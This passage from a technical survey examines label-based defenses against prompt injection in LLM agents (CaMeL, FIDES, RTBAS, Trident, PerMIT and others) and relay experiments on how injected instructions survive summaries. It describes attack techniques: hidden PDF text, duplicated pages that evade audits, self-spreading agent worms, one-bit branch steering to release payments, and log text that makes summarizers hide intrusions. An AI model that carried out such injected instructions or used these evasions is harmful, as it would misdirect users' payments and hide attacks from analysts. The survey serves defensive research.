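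Debenedetti and colleagues developed the pattern into CaMeL in 2025. As Girrens and Wang describe it, the privileged model translates the user's request into a program before it sees any tool output. For the email task, the program would fetch three emails, pass them to the quarantined model and send the result to the colleague. The quarantined model can fill in values while the program runs, but it can't add, remove or change steps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) summarizes this as separating control flow (the order of actions) from data flow (the values that pass between them).

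CaMeL also attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may receive it. Girrens and Wang call this record the value's capabilities. Before a tool runs, CaMeL checks these records against a policy written for that tool. For example, a policy might require a payee's account number to come from the company's supplier list. Such policies can express conditions that two labels can't, but the protection then depends on someone writing a correct policy for every tool. A design that shields its planner still needs this check. Girrens and Wang point to f-secure, which shields its planner but doesn't check the integrity of every tool's arguments. An attacker's value can therefore still reach a tool through a step that the planner chose correctly.

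A fixed program works badly when the right steps depend on what the emails contain. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email proposes a meeting, something has to read the emails and decide. FIDES chooses its steps one at a time, so its planner can either open a variable and accept the lower label, or ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, which a policy may treat more leniently than free text. *Language-Based Agent Control* does not use a tool-less model. Instead, an agent may start a second agent that has full access to tools, under the same restrictions as the first or tighter ones.

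### What FIDES proves and what it leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that the labeled loop can enforce explicit secrecy, a property they state for confidential data. Let g be the function that describes what a sequence of steps the agent has carried out does to stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if any two stores d₁ and d₂ have the same public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data. Changing a secret therefore can't change anything public, as long as the agent takes the same steps. The corresponding property for integrity is that changing untrusted data can't change trusted data if the steps stay the same.

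The proof doesn't cover the influence data can have on which steps an agent takes. An agent might post "approved" on a public board only if a confidential contract contains a certain clause. The post contains no text from the contract, but anyone who reads the board learns something about it. A stronger property, noninterference, would rule this out too. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an agent could use almost no tool that writes public data once it had used one that may have read a secret. They also exclude leaks through timing and through the size of network messages.

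For integrity, the gap is narrower than the theorem suggests. When the planning model opens an untrusted variable, its next tool call inherits the lower label, so the policy check can block an action that the untrusted text prompted. But the check runs only when the model requests a tool. If an email persuades the model not to warn the bookkeeper about a suspicious invoice, the model makes no tool call, so nothing is labeled or checked. FIDES also treats its final answer to the user as inconsequential by default, so the user may read an untrusted summary and act on it without a check.

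SPA handles more of these cases because its planner writes the whole plan in a small language with visible branches. If a branch depends on an untrusted value, SPA can apply that value's label to the actions inside the branch before anything runs. Trackers for ordinary code use the same method, and it works here because the plan is code. SPA can't use it inside the quarantined model, so it labels that model's entire output.

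### Keeping only the labels of influential inputs

Several groups have tried to reduce label creep by finding out which inputs a model used. In *Sightline* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues measured the possible gain in ordinary programs that call language models. They examined calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs that programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. The minimum rule was right to carry the label over for the rest.

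Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether the model could have given its answer without the untrusted documents. With two integrity levels, the method first generates an answer y to a prompt x from all the documents C. It then measures how well the trusted documents alone, C_T, support the same answer. The test is

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C_T) ≤ λ,

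where U is higher when the model gives the answer a higher probability, and λ is the loss that the designer will accept. If the answer passes, the method discards the untrusted documents, generates a new answer from the trusted ones and labels it as trusted. Otherwise it keeps the first answer and the untrusted label.

In one example, a user asks for the population of New York City. A trusted source gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives about 8 million. The agent can answer from the trusted source alone. The method worked less consistently on news articles. In tests with Llama-2 models and ideal document retrieval, the smaller model raised the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible, and the larger one in 39%.

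An error in the test can't give an attacker's text a trusted label, because only a new answer, generated without the untrusted documents, can get the higher label. An attacker can still affect which answer the user gets, which is a form of implicit influence. A page that pulls the first answer away from the trusted sources can make the test fail, which leaves the label low and may block a later action.

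Because of the same safeguard, the method can't help with the Northfield summary. The account number appears only on the untrusted page, so the model can't report it without that page. More generally, the method can't remove the source's label from a summary that needs the source's content. It may help in mixed contexts, where untrusted text is present but the task doesn't require it.

### RTBAS and redaction

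Zhong and colleagues built RTBAS for agents that make many tool calls in one conversation. Before each new step, a screener marks the parts of the history that the step is likely to need. The screener is either a second language model or a small classifier trained on attention scores, which indicate how strongly each output token depends on each part of the input. RTBAS takes the lowest level among the marked parts, removes everything below it from the history, and has the agent generate its next step from what remains. If the resulting tool call doesn't meet the policy, RTBAS asks the user to confirm it.

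This fixes the drift that made LOMAC's rule awkward. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has read the Northfield page and then has to pay another supplier, whose details are on file. If the screener marks only trusted parts as necessary, RTBAS removes the page, and the payment is trusted. If the agent has to pay Northfield itself, the page is necessary and the user has to decide.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, RTBAS prevented every attack that violated its policy. One injection was in text the researchers had labeled trusted because the user had written it, so RTBAS didn't track it. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the judge model and by 7.4% with the attention screener. Completion fell most on the Slack tasks, because many of them require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on it. In the banking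 tasks, the judge version raised the average cost per task from about 1.5 to 3.2 cents and the time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

As with Siddiqui and colleagues' method, the agent never sees text with a lower integrity level than the one assigned to its next step. If the screener wrongly marks an untrusted page as irrelevant, RTBAS removes the page, and the agent may fail at its task for lack of information. If the screener wrongly marks the page as relevant, the label drops and the user gets an unnecessary approval request. Zhong and colleagues conclude that screener mistakes can't compromise security. However, an attacker could write text that makes the screener repeatedly mark it as relevant. The user would have to approve or refuse a call each time, and Zhong and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking.

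### Dropping labels without running the model again

Running the model twice takes more compute, so other methods estimate influence from a single run and keep the original output. Unlike with two runs, an error in the estimate can leave the output without the label of a text that influenced it.

GIF measures influence in bits. To calculate it, Štorek and colleagues make small changes to the numbers that represent a stretch of input and measure how much the probabilities of the next token shift. In their example, a candidate's CV contains an order to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The planted order has 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, and the employer's hiring criteria have 27. Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF doesn't underestimate influence, but the proof covers only small changes to the input that the model read.

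Xu and colleagues show why this isn't enough to prove that an input had no effect. For example, a model might choose between "pay" and "hold" with scores 20u and 0, where the untrusted input sets u. At u = 1, the model chooses "pay" with near certainty. A tiny change in u barely affects that probability, and the gradient of its logarithm is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. But at u = −1 the model chooses "hold", so the input completely determined the decision. Methods based on small changes are therefore weakest when the model is confident, as it often is in short decisions such as whether to pay.

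Their own tool, Sightline, uses attention instead. It learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used a piece of text, and sets its threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of true influences on average. In a replay of AgentDojo runs with a small open-weight model, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and none of the 34 attack calls got past a policy that blocked untrusted actions. The bound on misses holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can break that condition by writing text that influences the model without producing the usual attention pattern. AgentDojo's attacks predate Sightline, so they were not designed to evade it. A successful evasion would give the attacker's text a trusted label. Siddiqui and colleagues' method and RTBAS prevent this by removing the text.

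### Reconstructing influence after the run

Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint analyzes an agent's log after the run ends. It records which sources fed which tool calls and saves the labels with any notes that the agent stores. For each call to a sink, it checks for a unique marker that it added to earlier untrusted text, then for strings shared with that text, and then for similar meaning, which can reveal a paraphrase. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained neutral text. This check is meant to catch implicit influence, such as a web page that changes which tool the agent uses.

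Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content influenced the sink in 200 of them, and NeuroTaint missed 13 of those. It raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. Ten of the misses involved content that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory, so a chain of summaries is among the hardest cases for the method.

Cai and colleagues also report that FIDES missed 92 of the 200 cases, but the baseline they tested relied on known paths between tools, so its score may not reflect how the full labeled loop would perform. In one example, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its data to an attacker's server, and they count this as a flow that FIDES can't detect. In the algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, however, a model that had read the search result would produce an untrusted call, and the policy for consequential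 actions would block it. The two systems are also hard to compare directly because NeuroTaint looks for evidence that a source influenced an action, while FIDES assumes influence wherever it was possible.

An attacker's text may fall below NeuroTaint's similarity threshold if it survives only as a loose paraphrase. The model that checks for implicit influence reads the original history, so the attacker's text could also include instructions to that model. An attacker could also plant the same instruction on two pages. NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so the other copy would still lead the agent to make the call. Xu and colleagues prove that this weakness affects any test that removes a single copy of duplicated content. Because NeuroTaint only audits finished runs, such an error would leave a false record of where an action came from. If a designer used NeuroTaint's results to decide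 which summaries to trust, the same error would let the attacker's text pass as trusted.

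## Conditions under which a label may be raised

Methods such as RTBAS and Sightline can't help with the Northfield summary, which depends on the stranger's page. For the payment to go through, someone has to raise the number's label even though a stranger supplied it. A system that never allows this is much less useful. When Louck turned off label raising in an experimental agent memory, attacks still failed every time, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

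### Endorsement

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Declassification, the counterpart for secrets, releases confidential information. A bookkeeper who phones Northfield Printing and then approves the account number is endorsing it. A parser certified under Clark and Wilson's rule C5 endorses an amount. Cecchetti writes in a dissertation that real systems need endorsement, but that unrestricted endorsement can compromise their integrity when attackers violate unstated assumptions.

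Reviewers can also use endorsements to decide where to look. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) proves a result about programs whose labels a type checker has verified in advance. An attacker who freely controls untrusted data can achieve no more against such a program than one who can act only where the program endorses or declassifies something. The theorem covers a small programming language, not language models. In an agent built on the same principle, a reviewer would check the bookkeeper's approval, the parser and any summarizer whose output gets a higher label than its input.

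### Non-malleability

Cecchetti and colleagues restrict what a program may endorse, and they illustrate why with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but a badly labeled program still lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's own bid, and Bob wins at the lowest possible price. Cryptographers call this kind of manipulation mauling, and an encryption scheme is malleable if an attacker can turn one encrypted value into a related one.

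The remedy is transparent endorsement, a rule that lets a program endorse information only if whoever provided it could have read it. A companion rule, robust declassification, stops attackers from influencing which secrets a program releases. Together, the two rules make up nonmalleable information flow. In Kanniwadi and Myers's restatement of this property, a program is secure if, for every attacker who can maul data, some attacker who can't could produce the same behavior and learn the same things.

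A summarizer could make the auctioneer's mistake. Suppose it can read both suppliers' web pages and the confidential quotes a company has received. Northfield, one of the suppliers, states on its page that its price is always one euro below the lowest rival quote. The summarizer looks up that quote and writes that Northfield offers 4,799 euros. If the program endorses this figure as Northfield's offer, Northfield has undercut a rival whose price it never saw. Transparent endorsement forbids this, but it still allows the program to endorse a false account number, because the page's author knows the number they wrote. Further conditions are needed to prevent other unsafe endorsements like that one.

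Agents need a broader condition as well: someone who controls only untrusted data must not be able to trigger or steer the raising of a label. Louck writes D(x) for the level that a defense assigns to an item x. The defense is malleable if an attacker can find a transformation τ, such as having the agent paraphrase the item, for which

D(τ(x)) > D(x).

Louck presents this test as an application of Cecchetti and colleagues' work, though their rule for endorsement is narrower, since it concerns what the provider could have read. A program that raises a summary's label whenever a model classifies the page as harmless fails Louck's test, because the page's author can keep rewriting the page until the model classifies it that way.

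### Narrow answers and how much they carry

A system can limit steering by restricting what the quarantined model can return. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues add a type to each label and rank the types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. Constrained decoding enforces the type by restricting the model's output to tokens that fit it. A yes-or-no answer drawn from a stranger's email is still untrusted, but its label differs from that of free text from the same email, so a policy can allow the answer to be used for a consequential action and block the text.

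In the calendar task, the agent should create an entry only if an email proposes a meeting. The quarantined model outputs yes or no, and the planner reads that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The strictest policy would still block the entry, because the planner has read an untrusted value. Costa and colleagues relax the policy here, reasoning that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. They left constrained answers like this one out of their benchmark experiments, so those results don't test the relaxation.

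An answer chosen from n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information. A series of k such answers has nᵏ possible outcomes, so it carries at most k × log₂ n bits.

| Answer | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of three suppliers on file | 3 | 1.6 |
| An amount from 0.01 to 10,000.00 euros | 10⁶ | 19.9 |
| A ten-digit account number | 10¹⁰ | 33.2 |
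| Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁸⁰ | 265.8 |

Thirty-four yes-or-no answers are enough to spell out any ten-digit account number. The types in FIDES don't reflect this accumulation, because combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. An attacker would have trouble exploiting this, since the planner chooses the questions and would have to ask for the number piece by piece. Still, a designer can't infer from the label alone that untrusted text has had only one bit of influence.

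A more serious objection is that counting bits measures how many options an attacker has, but not how much harm each option can do. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the agent to pay Northfield 4,800 euros, to the account already on file, once the goods have arrived. The quarantined model reads a delivery page and reports whether they have. Nothing has been shipped, but someone who can edit the page has marked the parcel as delivered. The model accurately reports "yes", and the agent pays. The payee, account and amount all came from trusted records, but one false bit released the money, and the same bit would have released 480,000 euros if that had been the amount due.

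The narrow type stopped the attacker from naming a new payee or adding an instruction, but the attacker could still choose among the actions the designer had attached to the answers. A designer can reasonably accept such an answer without another check if each of those actions would be tolerable after a false answer. An unwanted calendar entry is usually tolerable, but paying for goods that never arrive usually isn't.

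### Trident's budgets

*Trident* (2026) describes an agent that adds up the bits. One of its models plans the actions and never reads untrusted text. A second reads that text but has no tools. A third uses only trusted inputs to write the task's policy before the agent reads any untrusted data. A reference monitor checks everything the models produce.

The planner can query an untrusted email, but it receives an answer only if the answer comes from a fixed, finite set. The monitor counts each such answer against an influence budget, β. A yes or no counts as one bit, and a choice of one candidate out of n, or none of them, counts as log₂(n + 1) bits, whichever answer is returned. Any other result, such as an extracted account number, stays hidden. The planner receives only a name for it, which it can pass to a tool but can't use to read the value. The success or failure of a request may also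 give the planner information. If that outcome could depend on hidden data, the monitor counts one bit against a separate feedback budget, σ.

If the trusted inputs, user decisions and model randomness are fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) observable traces, where β and σ are the two budgets. A trace is the sequence of the planner's requests, the replies it receives and the calls the program executes. When both budgets are zero, there is only one trace, so untrusted text can't change the plan. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker. The proof assumes, among other things, that tools correctly report where their data came from.

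Counting the bits in an answer doesn't raise the label of the text it came from, nor does it authorize an action. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email, which contains an invoice and an injected line giving new bank details. The planner receives one bit indicating that the email contains an invoice and about 1.6 bits identifying which of three vendors on file sent it. The policy requires the account to come from the vendor's trusted record, so the monitor blocks payment to the injected account. No trusted record contains the amount, so the policy accepts it from the email up to a cap of $5,000, which limits the possible loss without raising the amount's untrusted label.

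The budgets wouldn't have prevented the payment for undelivered goods, because triggering it needed only one bit of information. The paper acknowledges this problem, known as branch steering, and notes that the design also doesn't stop a misleading summary that leads to no tool call.

In practice, useful work takes many bits. The researchers tested Trident on 45 tasks, in 43 of which untrusted content decides part of the plan. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. A total of 24 bits permits about 16.8 million traces. The researchers set the budgets too high to matter during the tests and credit the results to sealed content, the policies and user review. They then replayed the recorded runs with each budget capped at 32 bits. For GPT-4.1, if the user approved every request, the cap lowered attack success only from 4.1% to 3.1%,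 and it lowered task completion under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%. The budgets provably limit steering, but most of the protection in these tests came from the other defenses.

### Origin-bound authority

Louck's design for agent memory, published in June 2026, bases an item's authority on its origin, not on how much it can express. When the agent saves an item, a trusted monitor records the channel it arrived on. Items from the user or a trusted tool may lead to consequential actions such as payments. The agent's own notes may only inform its answers, and untrusted items have no authority to act.

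Louck identifies three ways to launder an untrusted item and gives a rule against each:

- In self-summarization, the agent rewrites a web page as its own note. The monitor gives the note the lowest level among its sources, however harmless the new wording looks.
- In a trusted-tool echo, an attacker's text goes into a trusted tool and comes back as the tool's result. The monitor can't see inside the tool, so it gives the result the lowest level among the inputs. It trusts a result only if the tool is on an approved list and all of its inputs are trusted.
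- In manufactured corroboration, the attacker plants the same false statement in several places. The monitor ignores this agreement, because only trusted parties can support a higher level.

Before a payment, the monitor checks whether any untrusted item in memory led to the account number. If one did, at least two independent trusted principals (people, organizations or systems with their own identities) must confirm the number. For Northfield, an internal supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would be enough. Without that confirmation, the user has to approve the payment. The approval works only once, and only for that tool, account and amount.

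Principals count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no common source of data. A supplier register that copies its account numbers from suppliers' web pages would not be independent of those pages. Louck tested the condition on three models by letting an attacker take over trusted principals. Attacks never succeeded with only one compromised principal. With two that shared a source, attacks succeeded in 67% of runs when the monitor counted votes, and in none when it treated the pair as one. Attacks also succeeded in 67% of runs with two independent compromised principals, but a threshold of three stopped them. Louck didn't measure how often routine actions have two independent trusted sources. The user has to confirm more actions when those sources are missing.

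The machine-checked proof covers a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two principals. A program examined all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which an untrusted item caused a consequential action without the required support or approval. The same method found a short attack on a defense that judges items by their content, in which the agent saves an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on it. To go beyond the small model, Louck had the program check that each possible step preserves a condition that implies security. Louck argued partly by hand that this holds for any number of items and sessions.

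The guarantee depends on correct origin labels. If an attacker controls a trusted tool, the monitor labels the tool's output as trusted. The monitor must also identify which items led to the account number. In some experiments, Louck inferred this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. An agent that pieces a number together from fragments in its context window could also escape the check. The rules apply to consequential actions, so untrusted memory can still bias what the agent tells its user.

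### PerMIT's stricter rules

*PerMIT*, from October 2026, trusts fewer sources. It treats all tool output and anything the user pastes as untrusted. Distrusting pasted text closes the gap that Narisetty and colleagues pointed out in designs that trust everything a user enters. *PerMIT* trusts only values that the user typed or confirmed exactly as displayed. The acting model sees names in place of untrusted memory items. A separate reader without tools searches and summarizes those items, and its summaries stay untrusted.

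To pay Northfield, the agent must send the account number through a confirmation gate. The gate shows the exact number, its source and the user's original instruction. If the reviewer accepts, the program makes a trusted copy for the payment tool and leaves the original untrusted. The approval remains valid whenever the agent uses that number with that tool, whatever the purpose, date or amount. The agent could therefore use the number for another invoice months later without asking again. Louck's single-use approvals prevent this but require the user to confirm more often.

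Neither design has a way to check whether the reviewer was right, so an approved number may still belong to a stranger. PerMIT also allows a language model to act as the reviewer, which gives an attacker another model to persuade.

PerMIT's main proofs, also checked in Lean, cover a single user and runs of any length. They establish that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either a value the user typed or one confirmed for that tool, provided that each acceptance reflects what the user intends. They also compare two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed input, starting point, schedule and random choices but different untrusted content. If DT is the full record of what the gate displayed and what the reviewer decided, and Beh is the acting model's behavior, then

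DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Untrusted text can therefore influence the acting model only through material shown at the gate. Louck's proof has no equivalent limit, because it covers one run at a time and allows untrusted memory to inform answers. The machine-checked part of PerMIT doesn't cover its memory-sharing system, in which an item becomes available to other users without further review once enough users have endorsed it, and honest users can endorse a false item there too.

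PerMIT also criticizes one of Louck's comparisons. Louck built a baseline to represent CaMeL and FIDES, and direct attacks succeeded against it in 84% of runs and laundering attacks in 68%, the same rates as for an agent with no defense. The baseline treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted. Louck's appendix states this assumption and describes it as the most favorable one for that class of defense. PerMIT objects that the failures apply to this configuration and not to every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES. The objection is sound because, in the formal model of FIDES, the program labels whatever a tool writes, so a deployment that stored those labels with its memory would not automatically trust a poisoned note. Louck's figures measure what happens when a system loses its labels between sessions.

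### Judgment integrity as a test for summarizers

These designs raise labels by bringing in someone other than the summarizer. A designer might still hope to certify the summarizer itself, and Qu and colleagues offer a property that looks suitable. They write J(q, d) for the decision an agent reaches on a request q after reading untrusted data d. Judgment integrity requires that

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

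for every task-irrelevant change δ, meaning any change that wouldn't alter the answer of a correct reasoner. The research paper that praises itself, for instance, should get the same review score with and without the praise.

For a summarizer, J(q, d) would be the summary. A certifier would have to define an acceptable summary, as with rule C5, and decide which changes to a page are irrelevant to the task. If the output is a review score or a yes-or-no answer, the certifier can compare outputs exactly but must still decide which changes are irrelevant. That requires already knowing the correct answer with and without each change.

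Nobody can verify judgment integrity today for a model that reads free text. Qu and colleagues call it the least developed of their four integrity properties, and none of the 11 defenses they reviewed guarantees it. A tester can disprove it by finding one irrelevant sentence that changes the decision, but failing to find one proves little. If 1,000 randomly chosen changes leave a summarizer's output intact, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of changes drawn in the same way would alter it. That bound doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random.

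The theorems about Trident and PerMIT resemble judgment integrity because they also compare behavior under different untrusted texts. Both systems achieve invariance by keeping the text away from the model that acts. With zero budgets, Trident's planner receives no information from an email, so it makes the same plan whatever the email contains. A summarizer can't work this way because it has to read the page.

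Even perfect judgment integrity, like a proof of faithfulness, would not show that the source's content is genuine. A new account number on the Northfield page is a task-relevant change, so a correct summarizer has to report it whether or not the number is genuine.

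## Relay experiments: what survives a summary

Researchers use relay experiments to estimate how often an attack gets through a summarizer, which a designer can't learn from the low label on the Northfield summary. They plant an attack in a document, have one model read it and write something for a second model, and check what the second model receives or does. In most of the experiments below, the researchers fixed the attacks before testing began. An attacker who keeps adjusting a page until a particular summarizer passes the attack on is a harder test.

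### Following a marker through four stages

The best results for summarizing come from *Kill-Chain Canaries*. Wang put a marker in each planted instruction, made up of the word SECRET and eight random characters. There are about 4.3 billion possible markers, so one that turns up in a model's output almost certainly came from the attack. A program looks for the marker at four stages:

1. Exposed: the marker is in the text that the first model reads.
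2. Persisted: the first model writes the marker to shared memory.
3. Relayed: the second model reads the marker from that memory.
4. Executed: the second model puts the marker in a tool call, such as a request to send a report.

Many tests record only whether the attack finally succeeded. With four stages, Wang could also see where a failed attack had stopped.

The latest version of the paper covers 950 runs, 764 with the attack in text and 186 with it in a PDF. Wang tested two Claude models (Haiku and Sonnet), GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model on one task, summarizing a document and sending the result. In the text runs, all five models read the planted instruction every time, so any difference between them arose afterward.

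One of the four text scenarios was a relay between two agents. The marker entered shared memory in 0 of 40 runs with a Claude model as the summarizer, 3 of 20 with GPT-5-mini, and 8 of 8 each with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. Across all four scenarios, the attack succeeded in none of the 164 undefended Claude runs and in 53% of the undefended GPT-4o-mini runs.

Based on these figures, a Claude summarizer would probably have dropped the Northfield page's hidden instruction to pay immediately, and GPT-4o-mini would probably have passed it on. Choosing the right summarizer can therefore remove a lot of risk. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better or worse. Wang also couldn't determine whether Claude's filtering came from its training, its instructions or the design of its tools, so a designer who changes any of these would have to measure the filtering again.

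A good result on one route into an agent may not hold on another. Attacks on DeepSeek failed in all 24 runs when the planted instruction came through its memory, but succeeded every time when it came through a tool's output. Wang tried a filter on memory writes, an injection detector, a method of marking untrusted text, and all three together, and each defense failed on at least one route. The detector, for example, scanned the agent's outgoing requests and missed instructions that arrived in a PDF. The filter on memory writes did stop all six PDF attacks on DeepSeek, which succeeded every time without it.

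The PDF runs also weaken the argument that summarizing removes hidden text. Wang hid some instructions in tiny white type that a person wouldn't notice. The software that extracts text from a PDF ignores color and size, so the summarizer received these instructions as ordinary text. DeepSeek passed on the hidden and visible versions equally often.

Page format affects summarizers on the open web too. In tests by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, smaller models obeyed injections from real sites in up to 8% of cases when summarizing pages as plain text. When the pages kept their structure, models obeyed in only 0.2–1.1% of trials. Stripping a page to plain text before summarizing it may remove cues that help the model recognize a planted instruction. Most of these attacks were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The low rates therefore reflect the attacks that site owners and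 users were using at the time, many of which weren't aimed at agents with access to money.

### How to read zero successes

A result of 0 out of 164 doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true success rate were 2%, all 164 runs would fail about 3.6% of the time, so a rate of 2% is just about compatible with Wang's result. The 95% interval runs from 0 to about 2%. Only 40 of the runs were two-agent relays, and for those alone the interval reaches 8 or 9%, depending on the method of calculation.

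A rate this low can still matter for an agent that reads many pages. If each poisoned page succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k poisoned pages succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| True success rate per page | 10 poisoned pages | 100 poisoned pages | 1,000 poisoned pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

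All three rates are compatible with 0 successes in 164 runs. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who gets a hundred pages in front of the agent has a 63% chance of at least one success, and publishing a hundred pages is easy. A tester would need between 3,000 and 4,000 runs without a success to bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.1%.

Even that many runs of Wang's test would support only a narrow conclusion, because the test repeats a few plainly worded instructions on one type of task. The interval wouldn't apply to an instruction disguised as ordinary business text, or to false information that contains no instruction.

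A Claude summarizer passed on none of the attacks tested and would probably pass on few others like them. The data don't support the stronger claim in the abstract of the later version, where Wang writes that sending all memory writes through a verified model "eliminates propagation".

### When the model that filters becomes the reader

Wang also swapped the two models in the PDF relay, so that GPT-4o-mini read the document and wrote to shared memory, and Claude Haiku read the memory and sent the report. Claude Haiku included the marker in 67% of runs, although it had kept every marker out of memory when it was the summarizer.

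The 67% is two successes in three runs, with a 95% interval of 21% to 94%. None of the six runs with Claude Haiku as the summarizer in a same-model pair succeeded. If the model's position made no difference, both successes would still fall among the first three runs, rather than the other six, about one time in twelve. Wang therefore treats the reversal as a hypothesis for a larger study.

One possible explanation is that Claude Haiku distrusted instructions in a document but accepted the same instructions in a note from another agent. If so, a weaker model's summary would hide the text's outside origin, which is the cue a stronger model needs. Wang, whose paper has the strongest evidence for filtering by summary, also recommends that memory entries record which agent wrote them and which source they came from.

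Another three-run comparison suggests that wording matters. When GPT-4o-mini had written the memory entry itself, it never put the marker from the visible PDF text in its report, although the entry contained the marker. When DeepSeek had written the entry, GPT-4o-mini included the marker in all three runs. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it into something less like a command.

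### How attacks weaken from hop to hop

Studies of self-spreading attacks test the effect of rewording on larger samples. Such an attack is designed to make each agent pass it to the next, so researchers can count how many hops it survives. A hop is one passage of content from an agent or store to the next. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with chains of up to five hops. They compared an attack that agents had to write out again at each hop with attacks that spread through a web link or an installable skill file.

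| How the attack spread | Success per hop | Average chain, out of 5 hops | Chance of surviving 4 more hops at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote the text again | 74% | 3.0 | 30% |
| Agents shared a link | 86% | 4.1 | 55% |
| Agents recommended a skill file | 96% | 4.8 | 85% |

Each row covers 30 chains, and the last column assumes that the success rate stays constant. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rewritten attack's weakness to gradual changes in meaning. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, and precise directions became vague. Links and files led each agent to an identical copy of the attack, so its content didn't weaken, but some agents still declined to act on it.

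These figures probably overstate how much of an ordinary instruction would survive a summary. The rewritten attack included a request to be copied and a check meant to catch changes in wording, whereas a summarizer normally leaves things out. But an attacker can avoid rewording if the summary includes a link. A summarizer might drop a page's instructions but still link to another page for the full payment details. If the acting agent opens that page, it reads the attacker's exact words. The program would then have to label the second page as untrusted too, even if a trusted model supplied the link.

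*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures a slower kind of spread, in which people exchange ordinary files and each person has a separate assistant. The attack has to survive being saved in one assistant's memory, written into a new file and read by the next assistant. The paper reports that once an attack had reached one assistant, it had a 71% to 98% chance of reaching the next, depending on the model. In these tests, the researchers had tuned the attack to each model beforehand, and an outside service restored its original wording at every hop.

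Without the service, the probability was 73%, with an interval from 60% to 85%, and the surviving share halved about every 2.2 hops. The researchers ran this version on a different model, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure the effect of the service alone. However, they could check why copies disappeared. Assistants that had the attack in memory left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, though the later figures rest on few files. The instruction appeared word for word in 72–80% of surviving copies. Summarizers both omit and paraphrase text. In this experiment, omission therefore stopped more chains than paraphrasing did, whereas Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the loss to changes in meaning.

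The *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments also distinguish an attack's goal, such as a false statement about what the user prefers, from the instruction to pass that goal on. With all four models in the main tests, the goal reached more assistants than the goal and instruction together did. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the goal reached 98% of assistants and the two together reached 71%. Assistants often kept the goal but reworded the instruction. This matches the Northfield summary, which lost the order to pay but kept the account number.

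### What a marker can't detect

A marker shows that the attacker's text has reached a certain point. If an attack works by making the summarizer leave something out, the summary may contain no marker, and a program that searches for one would record the run as clean.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, studied such omissions in network security, where models summarize logs of suspicious activity for human analysts. An intruder can choose some of the text in a log, such as the address requested from a web server, and use it to try to change how a model describes the attack. Pandey and Bhujang generated logs of several kinds of intrusion, planted such text in them and had GPT-4o-mini process them. Each test condition included 120 malicious logs.

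In one condition, the planted text imitated the format of a finished analysis. In 96% of cases, GPT-4o-mini's summary left out the intrusion, softened it or concluded that no action was needed. None of the summaries carried the explicit label "benign", so a monitor that searched for that false label would have missed all of these failures.

The imitation of a finished analysis caused most of the omissions. Under the same conditions, plain commands to ignore earlier instructions worked in 7% of summaries, and text disguised as encoded data never worked. GPT-4o-mini evidently could describe these intrusions, so a general weakness at summarizing logs doesn't explain most of the omissions.

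Pandey and Bhujang then added defenses. The attack's success rate fell from 96% to 75% when they marked the log fields as untrusted data, and to 27% when they also removed suspicious phrases. It was 38% when they combined the markings with a fixed set of outputs. The fixed outputs prevented the model from repeating the intruder's text, but the text could still influence which output the model chose. A narrow answer to a question about untrusted content has the same limitation.

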